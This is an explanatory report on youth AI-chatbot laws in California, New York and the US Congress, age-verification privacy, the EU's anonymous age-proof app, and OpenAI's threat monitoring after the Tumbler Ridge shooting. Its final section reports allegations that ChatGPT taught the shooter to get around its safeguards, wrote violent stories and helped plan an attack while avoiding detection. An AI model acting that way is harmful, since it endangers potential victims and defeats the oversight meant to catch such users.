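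Some app users may face the stricter check too. For devices in use before 2027, operating system makers have until July to provide a way to enter an age, but the amended act does not clearly require owners to use it. If an owner ignores the prompt, the phone may have no age to send.

### What a company must keep about a child in crisis

Adam's Law also requires a company to act if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. It can't alert the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. This exception would protect a teenager with an abusive father only if the company knew about the abuse, which it would probably learn only from the teenager's conversations.

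Once a company has alerted a parent, it must keep for at least three years any conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, and it may not delete the account during that time. The same duty applies if the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in a case connected to the chatbot. If the child is 14, these conversations could therefore remain on the company's servers until the child is 17. The records may be a family's only way to find out what the chatbot told their child, or to prove it in court. Connecting a child to a crisis line does not by itself trigger the three-year duty, so a company that wants to hold less data has a reason to choose that option.

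Companies would have kept less data under an earlier draft. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, describes an "ephemeral mode" that would have been the default for children and deleted conversations from the company's systems within 48 hours. The final law only stops the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations, so the company can still store them. It also exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so a company can look for warning signs across several conversations. However, the June draft was more intrusive about alerts, because it would have required companies to notify linked parents within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of any of the harms the bill covers.

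The state itself learns little about individual children. Large companies must have an independent audit by 2029 and send the attorney general a summary. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, but the company may black out details to protect individuals' privacy. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

### New York's 12 banned features

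Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, apart from customer service bots, narrow-purpose tools and systems for a business's own staff. It bans 12 "unsafe" features for minors. Several concern dangerous content, such as sexually explicit material or encouragement to self-harm. Others stop the chatbot from pretending to be human, claiming a personal relationship with the user, offering personal opinions or using flattery.

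One of the bans prevents a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Hochul announced that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, according to LaCasse's article for the privacy association IAPP, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law's text is narrower, because it restricts how a chatbot uses the information but does not order the company to delete it.

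A company may offer these features only to users it has determined are not minors. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks apply, it must use a "reasonable age assurance method" that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. It may take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor.

Users must also have more than one method to choose from. LaCasse reports that one of them must not rely on government ID, but the bill allows that method to use ID if it keeps the user anonymous to the company. A company could apparently comply by offering two ID checks, one of them run through an outside firm that passes on only the result. That would protect an adult who doesn't want the chatbot company to know their name, but an adult without ID still couldn't pass.

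The company must delete the information it collected for the check immediately after attempting it and may not use that information for anything else. Data it needs to comply with other New York or federal law is exempt. The deletion rule also seems not to cover account history used to infer age, since the company collected that history for other reasons. A violation can cost up to $25,000, and the attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

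### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). On 29 June it was still awaiting a vote in the full Senate, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a commentary from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

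As rewritten in committee, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would require an age check only for AI companions, whereas the original bill required one for every AI chatbot. A company would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, unfreeze it only after establishing "with reasonable certainty" that the user is an adult, and repeat the check periodically. Anyone found to be a minor would lose access, even with a parent's consent.

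The bill would accept a verified form of identification, such as a government ID, or age information from a bank, an operating system or an app store if that information derives from verified identification. A company could also use "any other commercially reasonable method". Asking for a birth date would not be enough on its own, so California's unchecked signal would probably fail. For their signals to meet the federal standard, Apple and Google might have to start collecting identity documents from people who now only type in a date.

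A company would have to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit and never sell or share it. But it could keep the data for as long as "reasonably necessary" to verify that a user is an adult or to "maintain compliance with this Act". A violation of the age-check rules could cost up to $250,000, so a company would have a strong reason to keep proof that it checked, and the compliance wording might let it do so. Carvalho warned about this incentive in *The Age Verification Trap*. New York's requirement of immediate deletion is stricter, despite its exception.

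### Who learns what

The table assumes that the chatbot company runs any face or document check itself. If it hires an outside firm, that firm sees the evidence and the chatbot company may receive only the result.

| Law and route | The service learns | The device maker learns | The state learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, through an app | An age bracket | An unchecked age or birth date | Audit summaries and complaints |
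| California, through a browser | Whether the user is an adult, plus a face image or ID | Nothing new | Audit summaries and complaints |
| New York | Whether the user is an adult, plus the evidence until deletion | Nothing new | Complaints |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Whether the user is an adult, plus the evidence for as long as compliance requires | Verified ID, if the user proves their age through a device account | Evidence from lawsuits |

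None of the texts gives the government a list of chatbot users. A lawsuit could still expose individual records. The original GUARD Act expressly allowed the US attorney general to subpoena documents while investigating a company, but the committee's version omits that power.

### Checking the age of a child under 13

A face check can conflict with the federal law that requires a parent's consent before a service knowingly collects data from a child under 13. If a service scans a user's face to find out their age and learns that the user is nine, it has already collected the child's image.

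The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, said in a February 2026 policy statement that it would not take action against general-audience services that collect personal information without a parent's consent solely to determine a user's age. To qualify, a service must use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly and protect it. It must also tell parents and children about the collection, share the data only with firms that give written assurances of confidentiality, and take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to be accurate.

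The policy removes an obstacle to age checks, and it limits later use of the data more strictly than the GUARD Act does. It also lets a company scan a young child's face before any parent has agreed, so the child's privacy depends more on the company deleting the image as promised. A policy statement is weaker than a regulation because the commission can withdraw it, and because state attorneys general, who can also enforce the federal law, don't have to follow it.

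California's age signal avoids the scan, but a company whose app receives "under 13" can no longer claim it didn't know the user was a child and has to meet the federal consent rules.

### Treating everyone as a minor

Giving every user the children's version removes the need for age data, but the cost to adults depends on the product. Adults who use a homework tutor would lose little, while an app that sells romantic role play would have nothing left to sell. For a general assistant, California's default settings are severe. A freelance programmer who works with a chatbot all day would reach the two-hour limit before lunch, and the chatbot would remember nothing of the project the next morning. (The law exempts chatbots that an employer provides only to its own staff.)

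A company that takes this option may lift the limits on time, memory and notifications only if it has "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child. An app can get that knowledge from the device signal, but a browser user may need to prove their age. The option therefore still requires age data for any adult who wants more than two hours a day. Read literally, the exception covers only those settings, so the company would have to refuse romantic role play even to someone it knew to be 40. Nor could a parent relax the time limits for a child under that reading.

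New York's law applies user by user, so a company can start everyone in the restricted version and check only those who ask for more. If 300 of a service's 1,000 adult users ask, it checks only those 300. But New York's list is so broad that many adults would have a reason to ask. Someone with diabetes who wants the chatbot to remember the diagnosis tomorrow would have to prove their age first.

Other duties cannot apply to every user. Alerting a parent requires a parent and, in California, a linked account. The company learns from the link that the user is a child, so it can offer alerts without a separate age check, but the alerts reach only families that have set them up. A crisis-line referral, by contrast, works at any age, and California already requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for providing one to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts.

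Protecting every user can also mean examining more conversations. A company has to analyse what users write to judge whether a threat of self-harm is "credible and imminent", and if it doesn't know which users are children, it has to do this for adults too. It then collects less data about age but processes more of the most sensitive things that adults write.

### The argument over mandatory checks

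Bereaved parents have been central to the case for these laws. They attended the launch of the GUARD Act in October 2025 and the committee vote. At the signing in New York, Hochul shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. He had never told his parents what he intended, Hochul said, "but he had spoken to a chatbot about it". Alex Bores, a sponsor of the law, cited the Raine case and said lawmakers "cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and say they are not taking the children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

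These accounts explain why legislators acted, but they do not show how much an age check would have helped. A check protects a teenager only if the version for minors responds better than the adult one. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT's teen accounts gave mixed results. The stronger argument for checks is that some protections, such as a ban on romantic role play, are worth imposing on children but hard to justify for adults.

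EFF opposes age verification in any form. In its article against the GUARD Act, EFF argues that a system must "determine and record who you are" to verify your age, and that every conversation could then be traced to a verified identity. Activists, undocumented people and survivors of abuse might avoid chatbots altogether. The Discord breach supports EFF's warning that stored documents attract hackers. But its claim about identity is too broad, because California's signal carries an age bracket without a name, and a phone can estimate age from a face without sending the image anywhere.

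EFF was also criticizing the 2025 version of the GUARD Act, and the committee has since limited age checks to AI companions. EFF's concern about vague definitions still partly applies. The definition of a companion now includes a chatbot that simulates "emotional interaction" with the user and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures", which might cover a general assistant that comforts someone after a divorce. EFF's point about repeat checks still fully applies, because a company must either keep the data from the first check or collect it again.

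Supporters reply that good design can protect both children and privacy. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called for "strong, privacy-protective age assurance" when he endorsed the New York bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. New York's deletion rule and California's age brackets partly support this claim, but the GUARD Act's allowance for keeping data to "maintain compliance" does not.

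ITIF objects on different grounds in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It argues that chatbots offer support at hours when no trusted adult is available, and cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used them for mental-health advice. A ban would end that support for teenagers, and enforcing it would require adults to prove their age. ITIF also prefers age estimation to ID checks and quotes a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for one provider, Yoti. It does not give the challenge age behind that figure, and a high challenge age would send many young adults to a second check.

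As an alternative, ITIF proposes an optional "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for flagged users. Adults would reveal nothing about themselves. The flag would not protect children whose parents never switch it on, and these may be the children with the least supervision. ITIF answers that bans are imperfect as well, because children get round them.

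ITIF opposes age checks for all users, but its flag resembles California's law in that both record age information on the device and trust the person who sets it up. California requires this information for every user, which covers more children but also collects data about adults. ITIF's flag would also reach websites, which California's signal mostly does not. Either design tells a dishonest app which of its users are children.

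### What the Supreme Court left open

The US Constitution strongly protects speech, and an age check can burden adults who want to read or talk anonymously. On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. In his view, adults' right to see the material does not include a right to see it without proving their age, so the law burdens their speech only incidentally. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without burdening substantially more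 speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law burdens adults' speech on the basis of its content and should therefore face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

The ruling helps states most where a chatbot produces sexually explicit material, but even then a general assistant differs from a pornography site. In OpenAI's September 2025 usage study, games and role play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. The court did not decide whether a state may require age checks for a whole service because of such a small share of its use.

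Most of New York's banned features are not sexual. Children have speech rights too, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. If judges treat a flattering or opinionated chatbot as closer to a violent game than to pornography, the laws would probably face strict scrutiny. The GUARD Act seems to have been written with that test in mind, since its findings describe protecting children from AI companions as "a compelling governmental interest".

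States can reply that they are regulating a product's design. That argument is easier to make for a two-hour limit or a ban on push notifications, which apply whatever the chatbot writes, than for a ban on opinions. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge hearing Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that it does. Even if the output is not speech, an adult who types a question and reads the answer can claim speech rights of their own.

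California's law lets companies choose between checking ages and protecting everyone, which may help it in court because it does not force them to ask for ID. A challenger could respond that both options burden adults. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept books from adults because the books might harm children. That precedent makes it hard for a state to require companies to give everyone the children's version of a chatbot, even though doing so would need the least data about age.

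## The European age app and anonymous proof of age

The European Commission has built a phone app that can confirm to a website that its user is over 18 without passing on a name, birth date or photograph. The proof is based on an official record, whereas the age signal that California will require from phones relies on a birth date nobody checks. Seven EU countries are piloting the app. In its most private mode, websites cannot use the proof to recognise the same person on a second visit. But that mode did not work on iPhones when the Commission declared the app ready, and no mode shows whether the person holding the phone is the person whose age was checked.

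### Where the app is available

The European Commission published the app's design in July 2025 and declared the software ready on 15 April 2026. Each country adapts the app for its own citizens. According to the Commission's *The EU approach to age verification*, countries can translate the app but cannot change its privacy features. They can release it separately or build it into the digital identity wallet that every member state must offer by the end of 2026.

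In a recommendation of 29 April, the European Commission asked every country to have at least one suitable age-check tool available by 31 December. The recommendation is not binding, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain are piloting the app within their national wallets, according to the Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the project's technical website. In November the site added instructions for testing the Danish and French versions, so those two may be the furthest along.

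Other countries have been less keen. Estonia and Belgium were resisting the app in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU updates age verification blueprint app amid debate on social media restrictions*. Biometric Update's *Europe's age verification app reaches technical readiness* reports that Luxembourg planned to launch its own digital identity in December 2026 and considered it a workable way to check ages. Many countries may also miss the deadline for the wallet.

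The app was first meant for pornography, gambling and other services already restricted to adults. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Kids Act that would give it a much larger role. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) explains that the act would bar children under 13 from social media, require parental supervision of accounts until 15, and rely on the app for enforcement. Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026) reports that the act would also extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the act.

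### How the phone answers "over 18?"

Clara, an invented user, was born on 14 March 2008. On 10 December 2026 she wants to use the romantic mode of a companion chatbot that admits only adults. Anyone born on or before 10 December 2008 is old enough.

Clara first enrols with an *issuer*, an organisation that her country has approved to confirm ages, such as a bank, a post office or a digital ID provider. The issuer may already know her age. If not, it can read the chip in her passport and compare her face with the photograph. It then writes a digital statement that she is over 18 and signs it with a secret key. Her phone stores the signed statement, called a *credential*.

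When Clara opens the chatbot, its website sends her phone a request that contains a new random number. The app shows her which site sent the request, and she approves it with a PIN, a fingerprint or her face. The phone's answer incorporates the random number, so nobody can record the answer and reuse it elsewhere. The site then checks the issuer's signature against a list of approved issuers that the European Commission publishes. According to the Commission's *Threat Model*, which sets out the app's known risks, the site never contacts the issuer, so Clara's bank does not find out that she uses the chatbot.

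### Why a reused credential can be traced

The issuer signs with ECDSA, a common signature method that uses points on an elliptic curve. Each signature is a pair of numbers, r and s, up to 78 digits long. To check one, the site computes a digital fingerprint of the credential, h, and then the point

R = (h/s)·G + (r/s)·Q

where G is a fixed public point, Q is the issuer's public key, and the divisions follow the rules of arithmetic modulo a large prime. The signature is valid if the first coordinate of R matches r. In practice, only someone with the issuer's secret key can produce a pair that passes.

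The issuer uses a new random value for every signature, so the pair identifies the credential, like the serial number on a banknote. Suppose Clara shows the same credential to the chatbot and to a dating site. Neither company receives her name, but if they compare records, they can see that she used the same credential with both. The chatbot company can then get her email address if the dating site has it. If the issuer kept a copy of the signature, it could add her legal name.

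### Thirty credentials, each used once

One solution is for the issuer to sign many credentials at once. The Commission recommends batches of 30 that last no more than three months. The app deletes each credential after one use, so the chatbot and the dating site receive different signatures. The issuer also gives every credential in a batch the same standardised dates, because an unusual expiry time could identify the user almost as well as a serial number.

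Thirty credentials over three months is about one every three days. Someone who needed a proof every day would run out within a month and have to enrol again. The European Commission acknowledges that an exhausted batch could make visits linkable for a while.

Batches also give Clara little protection against her issuer, which sees all 30 signatures when it creates them. If the issuer keeps copies and the chatbot company hands over the signature it received, the issuer can look up who she is. The Commission rates this risk as low because it expects issuers not to keep copies and because a rogue issuer would need the site's help. Its assessment depends on issuers following the rules, which users cannot check.

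### A proof that keeps the signature hidden

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a person can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Clara's phone keeps the credential and its signature to itself. In the general form of the method, it proves to the site that it holds a credential that meets four conditions:

- an approved issuer's signature on it is valid
- the birth date in it is on or before 10 December 2008
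- it has not expired
- the phone's own secret key, which belongs with the credential, has signed the site's random number.

The app expresses these conditions as a long, fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. One part checks the signature equation above, and another checks that 20080314 is no greater than 20081210. The phone runs the circuit on Clara's data and hides the intermediate results with fresh random numbers. It then has to pass unpredictable spot checks on the hidden results, which a phone without a valid credential would almost certainly fail. The random numbers change each time, so two proofs from the same credential share nothing that would let a site match them, a property called *unlinkability*. Even an issuer that kept every signature it made could not connect a proof to Clara.

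Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials since the early 2000s, but the early systems needed special signatures. The app uses a much newer scheme, Longfellow, which works with ordinary ECDSA signatures, so issuers do not have to change how they sign. In March 2026, Lueks and colleagues described a related proposal from Google as highly complex and not yet verified by other researchers. The Commission points to a 2026 peer-reviewed paper on Longfellow and three outside reviews from 2025, and says that later releases fixed the problems the reviewers found.

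Unlike in the general method, the issuer of the Commission's app credential compares the dates at enrolment. The credential records only that Clara is over 18, so anyone who extracts it from her phone does not get her birth date, but someone who enrols the day before turning 18 has to come back. Fixed age limits also prevent a site from narrowing down a birth date. If a site could choose any cutoff, 16 yes-or-no questions would be enough to find an exact date within a span of 100 years.

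The table shows what each party can learn from Clara's proof alone.

| Who is looking | Reused credential | Single-use credentials | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer | Who Clara is, but not where she goes | Who Clara is, but not where she goes | Who Clara is, but not where she goes |
| One site | That she is over 18, and when the credential returns | That she is over 18 | That she is over 18 |
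| Two sites comparing records | That one credential was used on both | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| The issuer and a site together | That Clara visited, if the issuer kept copies | That Clara visited, if the issuer kept copies | Nothing more |
| An eavesdropper | Nothing, if the encryption holds | Nothing, if the encryption holds | Nothing, if the encryption holds |

By default, the app encrypts its answer so that only the chatbot's website can read it, though an eavesdropper may still see that Clara's phone connected to the site. A backup method relies on ordinary web encryption, so an attacker with a fraudulent website certificate could read the answer but not reuse it.

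### Which phones get the stronger proof

Early versions of the specification did not require zero-knowledge proofs. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, pointed out in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that apps and websites "SHOULD" support them, which in technical standards is a recommendation, while issuers "SHALL" support batches, which is a requirement. The August 2026 edition of the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* made zero-knowledge proofs mandatory, with plain credentials as a fallback.

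Some phones may depend on the fallback. When the Commission declared the app ready in April, the proofs worked on Android but not on iPhones, which were to receive single-use credentials instead, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. That month the blogger Juraj Bednar objected in *EU Age Control* (2026) that unlinkability depended on the app's behaviour, not on mathematics. His objection holds for any phone that uses the fallback, because unlinkability then requires the app to delete each credential after use and the issuer to keep no copies.

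Websites must accept the fallback, so people with older phones can still pass. This requirement also lets countries turn Longfellow off if someone finds a flaw in it, and keep checking ages with plain credentials. The age limit would still work, but users would lose some privacy. A plain credential also reveals which issuer signed it, and therefore usually the user's country. A visitor from Cyprus would be easier to pick out than one from Germany. The Commission expects fewer phones to need the fallback over time, but its threat model gives no figures.

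The European Commission's *European age verification app to keep children safe online* (2026) calls the app "completely anonymous". This fairly describes what a site receives in a zero-knowledge proof but overstates the protection plain credentials give.

### Somebody still has to check who you are

Credentials last at most three months, and users have to verify their age again to get new ones, so Clara will go through at least four age checks a year. An issuer that already knows her age, such as her bank, may not need new documents. Otherwise she has to supply passport data and a face image each time, and a breach like Discord's could expose them if the issuer stored them. The Commission tells issuers to discard document images as soon as they have issued the credentials.

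In the Commission's demonstration, the phone itself compared the user's face with the passport photograph and sent no data to a server. This is the most private way to enrol, but it does not reach the project's target security level, so it is not secure enough for actual use, at least for now. A country that wants to offer passport enrolment has to buy a face-matching service and connect it to the issuer.

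### Lending and resale

Suppose Clara enrols on her 15-year-old brother's phone. His proofs are then genuine, and no site can tell them from hers. If each proof carried a serial number, a site might notice that one adult's credential was opening accounts for 40 people. Unlinkability prevents sites from tracking Clara, but it also hides this kind of misuse.

Lueks and colleagues see this as a weakness of any system that stores the result of an age check. A child needs only one older person to pass the check for them, and stronger cryptography helps very little. The Commission's design makes large-scale lending harder. The app asks for its own PIN or a fingerprint before each proof, and by default it checks whether the phone is near the browser that needs the proof. Issuers are supposed to limit how many batches one person can get. But the limit of 30 uses seems to apply only to plain credentials,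 because the app does not delete a credential after using it for a zero-knowledge proof.

Some of these measures require the issuer to keep track of people. It has to recognise Clara when she comes back in order to limit her batches or notice that she has enrolled on several phones. The Commission recommends logs that use pseudonyms and expire, but the issuer can only enforce the limit while it keeps the logs.

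The app could stop Clara's brother by checking, before each proof, that the user's face matches that of the person who enrolled. But users would then have to scan their faces each time they opened a restricted site. *X-rated Compliance Theater* also warns that tying proofs to a body or a device can make people identifiable again. The app's designers rejected continuous face scanning as a disproportionate invasion of privacy. They accept a "medium" risk from lending, arguing that no remote check can stop an adult who is sitting next to the child.

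If someone stole an issuer's signing key, they could do more damage than lending does, because they could create valid proofs for any number of minors. The basic design has no way to cancel individual credentials. Taking the issuer off the approved list would stop the fakes, but it would also invalidate the proofs of everyone who had enrolled there honestly.

### The scientists' objections

In 2026 security and privacy scientists published a joint statement against introducing large-scale age checks. They warned that people would get round the checks, lose privacy or be excluded, and that governments or companies would later use the systems for other purposes. The cryptographer Bart Preneel was one of more than 400 scientists who called for a halt, according to TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem*.

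Preneel is particularly concerned about people without official papers, such as refugees and migrants. Zero-knowledge proofs do not help them, because an issuer must first confirm their age. The Commission's design lets people enrol in person at a service point, which helps those who struggle with online identification, but the issuer still needs some evidence of age.

People also need a suitable phone. Bednar objects that Google and Apple decide which software can run on the phones that use the system. The Commission advises countries to build in security checks, such as Google's and Apple's services for testing whether an app is genuine. Someone who has replaced their phone's operating system, perhaps to avoid being tracked by those companies, might fail such a test. The designers did choose to allow older phones that lack secure hardware, accepting a higher risk that someone could copy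 credentials from them.

Preneel also fears that the system could end online anonymity and allow governments "to unmask people who criticize them anonymously". If the app works as designed, a government could not unmask someone from a zero-knowledge proof, even if it seized the records of both the issuer and the site. It could unmask someone from plain credentials if the issuer had kept copies. The fear is also about how the system could change later. The Commission advertises that countries can easily adapt the app to other ages, such as 13 or 65, and the Kids Act would already extend its use from adult material to social media. Once most people have such an app, a government that also wants sites to ask for names has less to build.

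### What a website can still ask for

The chatbot company can accept Clara's anonymous proof and still ask for her email address, phone number and bank card. If she has an account, the company also has her conversations. The proof spares her from sending a passport scan, but it does not make her anonymous to a company that can identify her in other ways. Websites can also recognise visitors through cookies and similar trackers. The Commission says sites must not add these to age-check pages, but the app cannot enforce this rule.

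Any website can request a proof of age, because the Commission decided not to make sites register. This makes the system easy to adopt, and a site that has no good reason to ask learns only whether the visitor is over 18. The lack of registration could also make age checks common on sites that do not need them, and people without a credential would then lose access to more of the web.

A platform also does not have to use the app. Bednar points out that EU rules let it send users to an ordinary identity-checking company instead. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, which Lueks and colleagues summarise, may limit this. Under the guidelines, platforms should choose the least intrusive method when several are about equally effective. If regulators apply the guidelines and a free, anonymous option is available throughout the EU, a platform will find it harder to justify asking for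 passport scans.

### Faults found after release

Security researchers found vulnerabilities within hours of the April release, according to *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026), an article by the law firm King & Spalding. The Commission describes the public code as a reference version that shows one way to build the app and is "not a production-ready service". National developers are supposed to add the missing protections before release.

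This answer is reasonable for faults in the demonstration software. It also predates the researchers' findings, since Bednar traces a similar disclaimer to May 2025. But it does not fit well with how the Commission presented the app. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in April that the app was technically ready and that platforms had "no more excuses" for failing to check ages.

It also means the app's safety depends heavily on each country. The Commission's threat model lists 24 threats, from forged proofs to lost phones. For 20 of them, the risk rating assumes that the organisation releasing the app has taken further steps correctly. Nine threats are still rated "medium" after those steps. Besides bugs, Bednar sees weaknesses in the protocol, including exposure to attacks that pass a request from one person's device to another. The designers say the proximity test stops remote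 attacks of this kind, but only in the default mode.

A senior EU official had a broader answer to critics who say people can get round the app, for example with a VPN. The official called the app "the kind of barrier that avoids unintended exposure of kids", according to TechRepublic's *EU Declares New Digital Age Verification App Ready for Deployment*. Preventing unintended exposure is a modest and plausible goal for pornography sites, which a child may open by accident. It is less convincing for the Kids Act, because a 12-year-old who signs up for social media does so deliberately.

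### Double anonymity on 154 adult sites

France had already required something similar of pornography sites. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must offer at least one method with *double anonymity*, in which the age checker does not learn which site the person is visiting and the site does not learn who the person is. Italy's guidelines require the same. France also forbids sites from linking the result of a check to the visitor's account.

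*X-rated Compliance Theater* shows how far sites had followed these rules. Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano listed the 100 adult sites with the most traffic in each of four countries in November 2025. They removed duplicates and sites outside the study's scope, then opened each of the remaining 154 through a connection in each country.

| Country | Sites with an age check, out of 154 | Of those, sites claiming to offer double anonymity |
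|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 | 40 |
| France | 38 | 29 |
| Germany | 7 | 3 |
| Italy | 4 | 4 |

All four countries had laws requiring age checks, yet most sites had none. The British figure is lower than Ofcom's later count of 64 in the top 100, partly because the 154 sites include some that are popular mainly in other countries.

Nine of the 38 sites with checks in France did not claim to offer double anonymity, which appears to breach the French standard. In Britain, 40 sites claimed to offer it, although no British rule requires it. The same two age-check companies dominate in both countries, so British visitors may be getting a feature that the companies built for France.

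The researchers concluded that users generally could not verify these claims, because they cannot see how the companies handle data. The most common method was an age estimate from a selfie, which sites offered in 105 of the 118 cases where the researchers found a check. No site used a national electronic identity. The researchers also tested ways to get around the checks, and every provider of face-based estimates failed at least one test.

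The Commission's app would give users somewhat better evidence. Its code is public, so researchers can examine what it is designed to send. If a phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, the user does not have to trust the issuer or the site to delete anything, because their records contain nothing that could link them to each other. The user still has to trust that the national app was built from the code researchers examined.

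## Monitoring conversations for threats: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A company that wants to warn the police about dangerous users has to look at what people write, whereas a phone can prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing anything else. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over signs of possible violence but decided not to tell the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia.

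### A ban without a police report

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account, and staff reviewed it. The staff considered referring the user to the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). According to The Republic, OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

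On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She then killed herself. A police spokesman confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, after the attack.

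Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account. O'Leary wrote that work on the changes began "several months ago", apparently before the shooting, but did not mention any attempt to recheck accounts banned under the old criteria.

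O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public. A looser referral rule would not have helped OpenAI find it sooner. To recognise returning users, a company has to keep identifying information on everyone it bans, such as a phone number or device details, and compare it with new accounts. O'Leary promised to improve this system and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

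Later disclosures have raised doubts about ChatGPT's own behavior. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September an American journalist revealed conversations in which the chatbot taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes a 90-page lawsuit that quotes more of the chats. McQue's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that, according to the court filings, OpenAI also failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings.

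These are allegations, and it matters which account the messages came from. If the first account contained a plan, OpenAI's reviewers misjudged what they read, but if the plan was only in the second, the main failure was not detecting it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. In September the province sued OpenAI in California over the failure to warn, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

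### How a message reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company uses automated systems to analyse what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, which are trained to sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which can examine a passage at more length.

Suppose these systems flag a man who writes that he wants his manager dead. A trained reviewer reads the message, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in his past behaviour. If he is drafting a crime novel, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If he has broken the rules, OpenAI can ban him, and he can appeal. If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, the case goes to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and, in difficult cases, advice from mental health experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an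 imminent and credible risk to other people.

OpenAI treats suicidal users differently from users who threaten others. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it does not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy, and that ChatGPT directs them to crisis lines instead. However, some people plan to kill both themselves and others.

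OpenAI largely sets the threshold itself. The US Stored Communications Act lets a company volunteer user data in an emergency but does not require it to, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's one billion users are dangerous. The system flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It then catches 900 dangerous people, along with about 100,000 harmless ones:

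900 / (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

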